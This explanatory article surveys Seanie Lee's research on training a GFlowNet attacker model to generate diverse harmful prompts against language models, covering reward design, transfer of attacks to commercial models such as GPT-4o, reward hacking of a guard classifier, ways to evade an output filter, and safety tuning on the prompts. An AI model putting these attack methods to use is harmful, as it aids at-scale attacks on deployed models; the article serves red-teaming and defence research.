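# Seanie Lee's work on generating diverse attack prompts and training language models to resist them

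## Seanie Lee's research and the problem of finding varied attacks

Red-teaming a language model means searching for prompts that make it give harmful answers, so that its developers can fix the weakness before someone exploits it. Human testers did this first, and researchers have since trained language models to write the prompts. But once these models find an attack that works, they repeat it. Seanie Lee, a machine-learning researcher at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea, led one of the attempts to fix this problem. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write many different attacks, then used those attacks to train other models to refuse.

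Lee did the work during an internship at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. His coauthors there were Minsu Kim (also of KAIST), Lynn Cherif, David Dobre, Gauthier Gidel, Yoshua Bengio and Moksh Jain. The other coauthors were Juho Lee and Sung Ju Hwang of KAIST, Kenji Kawaguchi of the National University of Singapore and Esmeralda S. Whitammer of the University of Edinburgh. They released the paper in May 2024 and published it at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025.

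Lee's GitHub profile, seanie12, describes him as a Ph.D. student at KAIST who earlier interned at Apple in Cambridge. The profile is undated, but *T-MAP*, a March 2026 paper on attacks against AI agents, still lists his KAIST email address. He appears to have published only papers, code, and a blog on mathematics and statistics, so readers have to infer his views on AI safety from papers he wrote with others.

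Those papers cover many subjects. dblp's *Seanie Lee*, his entry in a computer-science bibliography, starts in 2018 with sentiment analysis and goes on to question answering, meta-learning, drug discovery and the watermarking of neural networks. Hwang co-wrote 16 of the 21 conference papers listed there as of May 2025, and Juho Lee, Dong Bok Lee and Kawaguchi also appear repeatedly. Lee's work on harmful content begins in 2024 and includes HarmAug and SafeRoute, on detecting such content more efficiently, and ThinkSafe, on safety data that reasoning models generate for themselves. Lee is first author of all three, according to dblp's *Sung Ju Hwang*.

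### Two earlier papers on text generation

A translation model usually learns by teacher forcing, in which it predicts each word from the correct preceding words. In use, it predicts from the words it has already generated, including mistakes it wasn't trained to handle. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One remedy is contrastive learning, which trains the model to place its representations of an input and the correct output close together and to push those of wrong outputs away. The wrong outputs are usually other sentences picked at random from the training batch. A pretrained model can already tell most of these from the correct output, so it learns little from them.

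Lee, Lee and Hwang (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation*, manufactured harder examples. Let H be the model's hidden states for the correct output y of an input x, and let g be the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to H, that is, the direction in which a change to H most increases the probability of the correct sentence. The method takes a small step the other way:

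H′ = H − ε · g / ‖g‖

The result lies close to the correct representation, but the model now assigns the correct sentence a low probability. When the researchers decoded such points, which they call imposters, they got garbled text. To build hard positive examples, they first pushed H away from the representation of the input, then pulled the model's predicted words back towards what they were before. The resulting point is far from the input but keeps the meaning, often with one word swapped for a synonym. Training then rewards the model for rejecting the imposter and accepting the hard positive example.

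On Romanian-to-English translation, the method raised a small pretrained model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, from 32.43 to 33.96. Contrastive learning with random wrong sentences lowered it to 32.03, which supports the diagnosis. The gain was modest, and a different system in the same comparison reached 38.5. Hard positives accounted for most of the gain in translation, scoring 33.50 alone, compared with 32.55 for imposters alone. In summarization, imposters alone came close to the full method's result.

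In the other, slightly older paper, *Generating Diverse and Consistent QA pairs from Contexts* (2020), Lee, Lee and colleagues set out to generate question-and-answer pairs from a paragraph to train question-answering models. Dong Bok Lee is the first author and Seanie Lee contributed equally, with affiliations at KAIST and the company 42Maru. A paragraph supports many good questions, but a model trained only to maximize the likelihood of its training text tends to produce a few generic ones.

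Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a model that draws random hidden variables and turns them into an output. It first draws a variable for the question, then one for the answer that depends on the first. It then selects a span of the paragraph as the answer and writes a question to fit it. The writing step involves no chance, so all the variety in the questions comes from the hidden variables. A second part of the training objective keeps the pairs coherent by training a small classifier to separate genuine pairs from shuffled ones and favouring generated pairs that the classifier identifies as genuine.

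Lee and colleagues tested the generated question-answer pairs in two ways. They first trained a question-answering model only on generated pairs and tested it on human-written questions from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. The model gave exactly the right answer 71.18% of the time, compared with 60.49% when trained on pairs from the best earlier generator. They then trained a model on the human-written questions and tested it on the generated ones. It scored 38.80%, compared with 74.23% on questions from the same earlier generator. A low score on this second test can mean that the generated questions cover material the human-written ones do not. Lee and colleagues note that nonsense questions would also produce a low score, so the second result is meaningful only when the first score is high.

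Neither paper is about safety, and Lee and his coauthors present their later red-teaming method as building on other people's work in reinforcement learning and probabilistic sampling. The link to that method is an outside observation, but the resemblance is fairly close. Like automated red-teaming, the question generator has a task with many good outputs, and its authors argue that quality and variety must be measured together because either is easy to get alone. The contrastive method, also like automated red-teaming, produces examples that a model currently handles badly and trains on them.

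### Attacker, target and guard

Automated red teaming uses three models. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model being tested responds, and a guard model, which is a classifier, scores how harmful the prompt or the response is. Prompts with high scores count as successful attacks. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) described this process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Working at DeepMind, they targeted a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a guard model they had trained to recognize offensive replies.

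The guard model's judgement serves as the measure of harm throughout, but it is sometimes wrong. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. A miss is worse, because the attacker gets no reward for a kind of harm that the guard model fails to detect, so the search never explores it. Perez and colleagues therefore described their method as a complement to human testers and did not promise that it would find every failure. Lee and colleagues likewise call their toxicity score a proxy, since the real harm of a text often depends on who reads it and where.

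After the attacker finds prompts that draw out harmful responses, safety tuning trains the target model further on the harmful requests paired with refusals, until it refuses by itself. If the prompts are all rewordings of one trick, the model may learn to refuse that trick but remain vulnerable to others. Testing the model with such prompts before tuning is also misleading, because it reveals little about other kinds of attack. The attacker therefore has to find prompts that work and that differ from each other. The prompts should also read like ordinary language, since a simple filter can catch gibberish.

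### Red-teaming as reinforcement learning

The cheapest attacker is an ordinary language model with a request for questions. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions this way, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, 18,444 in all. That is a useful haul but an inefficient one. To raise the rate they turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and shifts probability towards whatever scored well. The attacker's reward was higher the more offensive the guard model judged the reply. In the notation of later papers, the attacker π is trained to maximize

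E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt from the attacker, y the target's response, r the guard model's score and π₀ the attacker as it was before this training. The first term is the average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the attacker has drifted from π₀. It keeps the prompts close to natural language, and Perez and colleagues added it specifically to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-scoring prompt.

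The method only partly worked. With the weakest penalty tested, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew offensive replies, over ten times the original rate. But 78% of those questions contained the same word, because the attacker kept repeating one kind of question that worked, a failure called mode collapse. A target model could learn to refuse questions containing that word and pass most of the test while being hardly any safer. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as hard and as varied as those of paid human adversaries, but a smaller share drew offensive replies than with the weakest penalty.

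The first term of the formula causes this. Suppose three prompts score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.10. An attacker that writes only the first earns an average reward of 0.95, while one that writes the first two equally often earns 0.945. An attacker trained only to maximise reward therefore does best by never writing the second prompt, though anyone doing safety tuning would want both. If the first two prompts had the same score, every split between them would earn the same average, so the reward would not favour an even one. Whichever prompt the attacker happened to try first would become more probable, so the attacker would write it more often and its probability would rise further.

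The penalty cannot fix this, because it favors staying close to the old model and has no term for trying something new. If λ is high, the attacker resembles π₀, which rarely writes a successful attack, and if λ is low, the reward dominates the objective.

### Paying the attacker for novelty

Other groups therefore tried to build variety into the reward. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework for red-teaming without a ready-made guard model. To counter mode collapse, it rewards the attacker when the target's responses differ from each other. This encourages new prompts only indirectly, because old prompts can keep producing varied responses.

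Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, rewarded the novelty of the prompts themselves. They borrowed the idea from research on exploration, where a learning agent receives a bonus for reaching states it has not seen. Their attacker maximizes

E[ r(y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λₑ · log π(x) + Σᵢ λᵢBᵢ(x) ]

The third term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being less predictable. The terms Bᵢ are the novelty rewards. One falls as a prompt shares more short word sequences with the attacker's earlier prompts. The other falls as its meaning gets closer to theirs, measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Both therefore fall each time the attacker repeats a prompt.

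The added variety seems to come from that memory. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus slightly increased the variety of meanings but not of wording, whereas the novelty rewards clearly improved variety. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, helped less than the novelty rewards did. No setting of λ matched the full method on both success and variety. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the novelty-seeking attacker also found more successful prompts than the plain one, presumably because it explored more widely.

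Their most quoted test is harder to interpret. An attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 chat, which Meta had tuned for safety and which had scored 0% on an earlier toxicity test. But "toxic" here means that a classifier gave the reply a high score, and some of the examples in the paper look like classifier errors. One reply with a toxicity score of 94% is a statement that a language model cannot realistically become a doctor. The test therefore shows that the attacker could find prompts whose replies the classifier scored as toxic, but it is weaker evidence of 196 failures in the model's safety training.

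Hong and colleagues measured variety over all the prompts the attacker wrote during training. An attacker that repeated one trick until it was no longer novel, then moved on to another, could score well on that measure and still be producing similar prompts at any given moment, including the end of training. This may not matter much for collecting a dataset, but it matters more to someone who wants to generate new prompts with the finished attacker.

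Hong and colleagues name tuning as a limitation of their method. If the novelty weights are too large, they outweigh the reward for success, and the right size can depend on the task and the target. Lee and colleagues set out to address this difficulty. In their experiments, attackers with novelty rewards and entropy bonuses still tended to write either small sets of similar prompts or varied prompts that did not work, and a good balance was hard to find. They instead train the attacker to sample each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize reward. A model trained this way is called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet.

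## How the method samples attacks in proportion to a reward

Suppose an attacker model can write only three prompts, A, B and C, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. An attacker that only maximizes reward writes A every time. One that samples in proportion to reward writes each prompt with a probability equal to its reward divided by the total, 1.8, which gives 50% for A, 44% for B and 6% for C. The second attacker still favors high-reward prompts, but it writes both A and B instead of only A.

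The total is easy to compute for three prompts, but in practice it covers every possible sequence of words, which is too many to add up, so a GFlowNet has to estimate it during training. Researchers had already used GFlowNets to design biological sequences, and a group that included Lee's coauthors Moksh Jain and Yoshua Bengio had used them to fine-tune language models. Lee and colleagues applied them to red-teaming.

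### The reward

In the notation used above for reinforcement learning, the reward of a prompt x is

R(x) = exp( (1/β) · E[ log r(x, y) ] ) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

The left factor measures harm using the guard model's score (between 0 and 1), averaged over the responses the target might give. The right factor measures fluency. The attacker before this training, π₀, assigns gibberish a tiny probability, so gibberish gets a tiny reward.

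The constants β and γ, called temperatures, control how sharply each factor separates good prompts from bad ones. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 1, which raises the guard score to the tenth power and leaves the fluency term unchanged. If the numbers in the toy case were guard scores and the three prompts were equally fluent, the attacker would now write A 76% of the time, B 24% and C almost never.

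A target can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so the method samples five responses to each prompt and averages the logarithms of their scores, which heavily penalizes unreliable prompts. If four responses score 0.9 and the fifth is a refusal that scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.72, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a score of 0.37. Raising the score to the tenth power then makes the reward about 8,000 times smaller than if all five responses had scored 0.9.

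### Trajectory balance

To make the attacker's probabilities match these rewards, Lee and colleagues use a loss from *Trajectory balance* (2022), a paper that Jain and Bengio also co-wrote:

L(x) = ( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

π(x) is the probability that the attacker currently writes x, found by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Z is a single number that training adjusts along with the attacker. The loss for a prompt is zero when π(x) = R(x)/Z. If it is zero for every prompt, Z must equal the sum of all the rewards, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, and the attacker then samples exactly in proportion to reward.

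In the toy case, suppose Z has reached its correct value of 1.8 and the attacker writes A 80% of the time, B 18% and C 2%. For A, the ratio Z · π(x) / R(x) is 1.6, which is too high, so training makes A less likely. The ratios for B and C are about 0.41 and 0.36, so training makes both more likely.

A bad estimate of Z distorts these corrections. If the estimate were 3.6, the ratio would be 2 for all three prompts even if the attacker's proportions were exactly right, and the loss would push all three probabilities down. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (*Stable-GFlowNet*, 2026) argue that Z is hard to estimate over so many possible prompts and that this makes training unstable.

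### Learning from stored prompts

The loss can be computed for any prompt, including one the current attacker would rarely write, so Lee and colleagues also train on earlier prompts, which they store with their rewards in a replay buffer. For each training example, the method randomly either takes a prompt from the buffer or has the attacker write a new one. For some new prompts, it also varies the randomness of the attacker's word choices to produce prompts the attacker would otherwise rarely write. New prompts go into the buffer once the guard model has scored them, and reusing them requires no further queries to the target.

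The buffer probably matters more than the toy case suggests. Real reinforcement-learning attackers, including the ones that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, don't simply maximize reward, because they also carry the KL penalty. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, point out that the best possible solution to the penalized objective is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/λ )

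which is also spread over many prompts. With γ at 1, it has the same form as the distribution that Lee's attacker aims for, except that Lee and colleagues use the logarithm of the guard score. So the two approaches have similar ideal solutions and differ mainly in how training moves towards them. The usual reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from prompts that the attacker is currently writing. Once such an attacker stops writing B, it gets no further evidence that B works, and it can settle on A. A GFlowNet can draw B from the buffer and learn from it again.

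### Why the GFlowNet stage needs a second stage

Harm and fluency are hard to balance in practice. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three grammatical prompts, two long and one short. The guard scores are nearly equal, at about 0.94 and 0.99 for the long prompts and 0.96 for the short one. But the logarithms of the fluency terms are −83.09 and −87.53 for the long prompts and −25.96 for the short one. The original attacker is therefore about 10²⁵ times more likely to write the short prompt than the first long one. Much of that gap presumably comes from length, since each extra token multiplies the prompt's probability by a number below 1.

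With the default temperatures, a prompt as fluent as the short one would need a guard score of only 0.003 to earn the same reward as the long prompt that scored 0.94. A harmless but fluent sentence can therefore earn as much reward as a successful attack. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because although each long prompt is improbable, there are so many of them that together they can still make up a good share of what the attacker writes.

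Changing the temperatures creates other problems. A much smaller β makes the guard score dominate, and the attacker starts writing unnatural text that the guard model scores highly. A small γ makes fluency dominate, and the attacker writes natural but harmless sentences. Lee and colleagues tried 11 values of β between 0.01 and 1. With the GFlowNet stage alone, they got either a high success rate with little variety or varied prompts that mostly failed.

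Their solution, the smoothing stage, replaces the balance with two thresholds. During the GFlowNet stage, the method saves every new prompt with a guard score of at least 0.7 and a log-fluency of at least −100. It then trains the original attacker in the ordinary way to make the saved prompts more probable, weighting each equally. All three prompts in the example meet both thresholds, so they count equally despite the factor of 10²⁵ between them. Because the attacker is a language model, it also learns to write new prompts that resemble the saved ones.

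On Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-tuned model from Google, the smoothing stage raised the success rate from 11.57% to 85.16%. It also made the choice of β much less important. Kwon and colleagues' experiments support requiring a minimum fluency instead of multiplying the reward by fluency. Using the same trajectory balance loss, they found 65 distinct attacks with the minimum and 14 with multiplication.

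The finished attacker therefore no longer samples in proportion to the reward, because a saved prompt with a score of 0.7 counts as much in training as one with 0.99. In the full method, the GFlowNet explores and collects good examples, and ordinary training on those examples produces the attacker that people would use.

### Results against single targets

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, as the attacker. The five targets were an instruction-tuned GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last three have safety training. Every method generated 10,000 prompts for each target, and a prompt counted as successful if the guard model scored the target's response above 0.5. To measure diversity, Lee and colleagues converted the prompts into vectors that represent their meaning and averaged the cosine distance between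 pairs. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and rises as the meanings diverge.

Only the full method combined a high success rate with high diversity across the targets. The other methods failed in different ways, most clearly on Gemma-2b-it. The success rates below are averages over five runs of 1,024 prompts each.

| Attacker | Success rate | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 shown five example attacks | 18.31% | Varied prompts, most of them ineffective |
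| GPT-2 trained on 3,003 known harmful prompts | 3.94% | Varied prompts, nearly all ineffective |
| REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm | 98.45% | Almost the same prompt every time |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0.00% | No effective prompts |
| GFlowNet stage alone | 11.57% | Varied prompts, most of them ineffective |
| GFlowNet and smoothing stages | 85.16% | |

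The paper's appendix gives different figures for the two simplest attackers, so those rows are best read as approximate. Even so, the GFlowNet stage alone surprisingly did no better here than showing GPT-2 a few examples, though it did much better against GPT-2 and Dolly. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training makes successful prompts so rare that the attacker gets too little reward to learn from.

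Results for Hong and colleagues' method, which uses novelty rewards, also depended on the target. It found working prompts with limited variety against GPT-2 and Dolly, and achieved a moderate balance between effectiveness and variety against Llama-3.1. None of its prompts scored above 0.2 against Gemma or Llama-2.

Replacing GPT-2 with Llama-3.2-1B, a stronger attacker, raised the full method's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 81.05% to 92.71%. Lee and colleagues also report a significant improvement in diversity, but the average distance only rose from 0.829 to 0.833. For the same pair of models, Bartoldson and colleagues list the GFlowNet stage alone at 100% success with a distance of 0.32, which means its prompts worked but were too similar. Adding the smoothing stage made the prompts much more varied but slightly less successful.

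These results have limits. The average distance can be high even when an attacker has only a handful of very different tricks, each repeated many times. The guard model used to train the attacker also judged its success, so the guard's consistent mistakes count in the attacker's favor. The three prompts in the fluency example are direct requests for harmful material. Lee and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which add text to get a refused request past a model's safeguards, to future work.

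### Ablation, cost and reward hacking

Lee and colleagues tested whether another method could collect examples as well as the GFlowNet by replacing the GFlowNet stage with the novelty-seeking attacker in attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat. The replacement produced no prompts that passed the thresholds, so there was nothing to train on. The GFlowNet stage produced 9,021, and the attacker trained on them reached a success rate of 62.71%. The GFlowNet explored far better than its main rival, but it may not be necessary, because simpler sources could also supply prompts. For instance, when GPT-2 was shown five examples, about 8% of the prompts it wrote succeeded against Llama-2-7b-chat. Generating many such prompts and filtering them might also provide a usable training set.

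The method was also faster to train. On the same target, REINFORCE took 127 hours and the novelty-seeking attacker took 103, while the GFlowNet stage took just under 42. A likely reason is that many of its training examples came from the buffer, where their rewards were already stored. The smoothing stage added less than two hours and needed about half the GPU memory, since it doesn't use the target or the guard model.

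Lee and colleagues used two guard models. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, scored responses from the three safety-tuned targets. A smaller RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier scored responses from GPT-2 and Dolly. Lee and colleagues report reward hacking with the RoBERTa classifier, in which an attacker earns high scores by exploiting the classifier's errors instead of drawing out harmful responses. The GPT-2 and Dolly results therefore probably deserve less weight than the others.

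A better guard model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues list the classifier first among their method's limitations because its score is only a proxy for harm. The other limitation they name is the computation needed to sample several responses from the target for every new prompt.

### Newer models and faster training

In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (August 2026), Ozcam, Onen and colleagues at the Turkish telecom company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University tried the method on more recent models. They used Qwen3-1.7b as the attacker, Gemma3-4b as the target and Qwen3Guard-8b as the guard model. They also revised Lee's starting data by removing near-duplicates and adding 600 manipulative prompts of their own.

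After supervised training alone, the attacker's success rate was 0.08. After the GFlowNet and smoothing stages, it was 0.79, and the average similarity between prompts had fallen from 0.62 to 0.54. So the gain in success carried over to newer models, and variety also improved, though by less. Ozcam and colleagues say that the prompts are still too similar. They give no figure for the GFlowNet stage alone, so it is unclear how much each stage contributed. The choice of guard model also affected the outcome. In English, an attacker trained with Llama Guard wrote more varied but less successful prompts than one trained with Qwen3Guard, while in Turkish the pattern was reversed.

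Bartoldson and colleagues presented *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, a system designed to speed up the method, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Lee is the sixth of the paper's ten authors. The original method alternates between writing prompts and updating the attacker, so each step has to wait for the other to finish. The newer system runs these steps on separate processors. Several "searchers" keep writing prompts and adding them to a shared buffer, while one "trainer" updates the attacker from that buffer and periodically sends the searchers a new copy. The searchers usually use a slightly outdated copy, but this is acceptable because trajectory balance can learn from prompts of any origin.

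The system also estimates Z from each batch instead of learning it. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later used a similar estimate to stabilize the training of much larger models.

With GPT-2 as both attacker and target, training time fell from 11.9 hours to 1.7. With Llama-3.2-1B attacking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 37.4 hours to 5.7. Training was about seven times faster in both tests, but the new system used four GPUs in the GPT-2 test and eight in the Llama test, while the original used one. Total GPU time therefore fell by about 40% in the GPT-2 test and rose by about 20% in the Llama test.

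The effect on diversity was mixed. For GPT-2, the average distance between prompts dropped from 0.65 to 0.42, while the success rate was almost unchanged at 94.5%. Using 64 GPUs raised the distance only to 0.49. For the Llama pair, the distance rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test the smoothing stage, which had most affected the balance between success and diversity in Lee's experiments.

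## Whether the attacks transfer and the safety training generalizes

Lee's attacker learns by sending thousands of prompts to a single target. A developer can do this freely with its own model, but an outsider attacking a commercial model would have to pay for the queries and might lose their account. The outsider could mostly avoid both problems if prompts found against a small open model also work on other models.

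Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Gemma-2b-it and tried 1,024 of its prompts on ten other models. Between 22.94% and 77.16% of them worked, depending on the model, compared with about 85% on Gemma-2b-it. In another test, they trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat, and 65% of a set of its prompts worked on GPT-4o, a commercial model it had never queried during training. The prompts appear to be mostly plain requests in ordinary language, which probably helps them transfer, since every model interprets them the same way.

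These models are old. Meta released Llama-2-7b-chat in July 2023, Google released Gemma-2b-it in February 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-4o that May. Results on somewhat newer models are mixed. Ozcam and colleagues found that English prompts trained against Gemma3-4b worked about as well on Gemma3-12b, while Turkish ones were much less successful. Kwon and colleagues trained a GFlowNet attacker against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its prompts succeeded 11% of the time on Gemma3-4B and 32% on Llama3.2-3B, with large differences between runs. They report a rate of 0.31% for gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but this is almost certainly a fraction, meaning 31%. The same column lists a rate of 0.09% for another method that found 78 distinct attacks, and 0.09% would be less than one success in 1,024 prompts. On each of these models, the successful GFlowNet prompts amounted to only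 three to six distinct attacks.

Lee and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to attack commercial models at scale, because the prompts transfer. As a defence, they propose running the guard model on the target's responses and blocking the harmful ones. This would stop nearly every attack in their results, but largely because the same guard is used to determine which attacks count as successful. Harmful responses that the guard misses would pass the filter, and they are also missing from the reported success rates. An attacker could also train against the target and the filter together, using a second guard model to evaluate the responses that pass.

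### Safety tuning on the generated prompts

A target that refuses by itself would be the better defence. To test whether fine-tuning could produce one, Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each attacker, paired them with refusals and trained a copy of Gemma-2b-it on each set. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. They then attacked every tuned copy with prompts from every attacker.

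The copy tuned on prompts from the full method did well. These are the success rates against it:

| Source of the attack prompts | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 shown five example attacks | about 15–18% | 1.68% |
| GFlowNet stage alone | about 11% | 0.74% |
| Full method, newly generated prompts | 85.16% | 3.75% |

The last row has the largest drop, which shows that the model did more than memorize 1,024 sentences. But the new prompts came from the same attacker as the training prompts, so they were probably similar in kind. The first two rows are better evidence of generalization because other attackers wrote those prompts. Most of those prompts had failed even before tuning, though, so the tuned model had fewer left to block.

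The paper's full table also covers REINFORCE and the novelty-seeking attacker, but both scored zero against every tuned copy, so those columns can't show which training data works best. The novelty-seeking attacker had never worked on this target. REINFORCE relied on little more than a single prompt, and tuning on any of the training sets was enough to stop it.

Safety tuning can achieve very little if it uses the wrong prompts. When a copy of the model was tuned only on prompts from the GFlowNet stage, 11.13% of that attacker's prompts still succeeded, compared with 11.57% before tuning. This is probably because most of those prompts had never worked, so the model was learning to refuse requests it already handled safely. The copy tuned on novelty-seeking prompts would be a useful comparison, but two entries in its row of the results table look like misprints.

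A model that refused everything would score zero in this experiment, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how often the tuned model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also did not test jailbreaks that a search algorithm optimizes token by token, or attacks spread over several turns. The attackers had trained against the original Gemma-2b-it and could not adapt to the tuned model, whereas a determined person would.

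### Changing the target during training

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Active Attacks*, which shares two of its five authors, Minsu Kim and Yoshua Bengio, with Lee's paper. Yun and colleagues argue that a GFlowNet attacker still settles on a few kinds of prompt that are easy to find, because little pushes it away from them once they work.

They solve this by safety-tuning the target after every 1,000 training steps on the successful prompts found so far, so that the attacker is no longer rewarded for repeating them. They then return the attacker to its starting state, empty its replay buffer and let it search for other prompts that work against the tuned target. After 5,000 steps, they pool the prompts from all the rounds and apply the smoothing stage to all of them. The extra tuning adds about 6% to the training time.

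Yun and colleagues tested the method on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared it with Lee's full method, including the smoothing stage. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four models.

| Target tuned on prompts from | REINFORCE attacks | Novelty-seeking attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 92.15 | 81.52 | 96.55 | 88.75 |
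| REINFORCE | 0.02 | 17.04 | 37.15 | 54.96 |
| Novelty-seeking attacker | 13.44 | 0.00 | 39.17 | 48.53 |
| GFlowNet (Lee's full method) | 6.61 | 16.44 | 2.11 | 28.14 |
| Active Attacks | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

REINFORCE and the novelty-seeking attacker both worked well before tuning here, so this table provides the comparison missing from Lee's experiment. The results mostly support Lee's claim. Training on GFlowNet prompts stopped most attacks from the two older methods, while training on either older method's prompts still let through more than a third of the GFlowNet attacks. But more than a quarter of the new attacks succeeded against the GFlowNet-tuned models, and almost no GFlowNet attacks succeeded against models tuned on the new attacks.

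Some of the averages include runs in which the model blocked no attacks. On Gemma-3-4b, the GFlowNet-tuned model blocked 66.67% of novelty-seeking attacks, with a standard deviation of 47.14 points over three runs. Blocking everything in two runs and nothing in the third would produce these figures. An attacker that repeats one kind of prompt tends to produce such results, since the model either refuses that kind or doesn't.

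Yun and colleagues emphasize the result for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The new attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the version tuned on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the version tuned on the new attacks. They report this as a gain of more than 400 times. That ratio means little, because 0.07% is about two prompts out of the 3,072 in three runs, and two more successes would have halved the ratio. The 31.28% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points. The averages over all four models, 28.14% and 0.24%, are steadier and support the same conclusion.

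The GFlowNet attacker's gaps are clearer when its prompts are sorted by type of harm. Llama Guard 2, the guard model in these experiments, sorts harmful content into 11 categories. In the examples that Yun and colleagues print for the Qwen model, the GFlowNet prompts all try to find out where someone is or lives, which falls under privacy, while the Active Attacks prompts cover six categories. The average distance between prompts may not reveal this narrowness, so Yun and colleagues also calculate a "categorical distance", which amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories. Active Attacks scored well on this measure, while the older methods mostly did not.

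Some of that breadth may come from the guard model's mistakes. One of the six examples is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which Llama Guard classified as specialized advice. The experiments also limited prompts to 20 tokens and responses to 30, so the guard often evaluated only the opening of an answer, and many of the openings in the paper are bland. The success rates are useful for comparing attackers, but they probably overstate how much real harm the prompts would cause.

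### Reusing the prompts to train other models

If attacks transfer, defenders could also save work by generating prompts against a small model and using them to tune larger ones. Yun and colleagues used prompts found against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to tune nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They then attacked each tuned model with a mixture of prompts from all the methods.

Lee's method did poorly here. After training on GFlowNet prompts, the original target model blocked 89.27% of the attacks, but the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models blocked only 64.65% and 61.91%. On five of the nine models, GFlowNet prompts gave less protection than prompts from an untrained attacker shown five examples. Results often varied by more than 10 points between runs, so the GFlowNet prompts may not be worse, but they show no consistent advantage. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,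 which blocked 99.71%.

After safety training on prompts from Active Attacks, all nine models blocked at least 97% of the test mixture. The mixture included Active Attacks' own prompts, which helps its score, but it also included prompts from the other methods. It seems that a set of prompts can succeed against many models and still be too narrow to be of much use for training them. Each model has its own weaknesses, and prompts that exploit the easiest failures of one small model may cover few of another's.

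Updating the target may not be enough to keep an attacker varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a defender that was also learning. After 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender, prompts for the same harmful behaviour had only 61% to 63% of their spread before training, while the success rate kept rising. Tava rewarded the attacker for success alone. Yun and colleagues used a GFlowNet, reset the attacker each round and kept the prompts from every round, and any of those choices might explain the difference in results.

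### Removing the estimate of Z

Kwon and colleagues, a separate group at KAIST and Naver AI Lab, kept the target fixed and changed the training loss. Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, appeared at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, in 2026. Instead of estimating Z, Stable-GFlowNet compares prompts in pairs:

L(x₁, x₂) = ( log [π(x₁) / π(x₂)] − log [R(x₁) / R(x₂)] )²

If two prompts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the attacker should write the first 1.125 times as often as the second. The total reward over all prompts, Z, cancels out of this ratio. Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal attacker is the same as under trajectory balance.

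They also changed training to ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may just be noise in the target's responses or the guard's scores. And they required prompts to meet a minimum level of fluency, which they judged by each prompt's seven least likely tokens so that long prompts aren't penalized merely for their length.

In their main test, against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they grouped similar successful prompts and counted each group as one distinct attack. The original GFlowNet method succeeded 93.75% of the time, but its 1,024 prompts included only about 18 distinct attacks and used a vocabulary of about 78 words. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 92.55% of the time and produced 134 distinct attacks.

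That comparison is probably unfair to Lee. Kwon and colleagues describe their baseline as Lee's public code with trajectory balance and a replay buffer, and they don't mention the smoothing stage, which increased variety the most in Lee's own experiments. Their baseline's diversity score of 0.33 also suggests they ran only the first stage, since it is close to the average distance of 0.32 that Bartoldson and colleagues reported for that stage with other models. So the gap between 18 and 134 shows an improvement over the GFlowNet stage, and the gap with the full method may be smaller.

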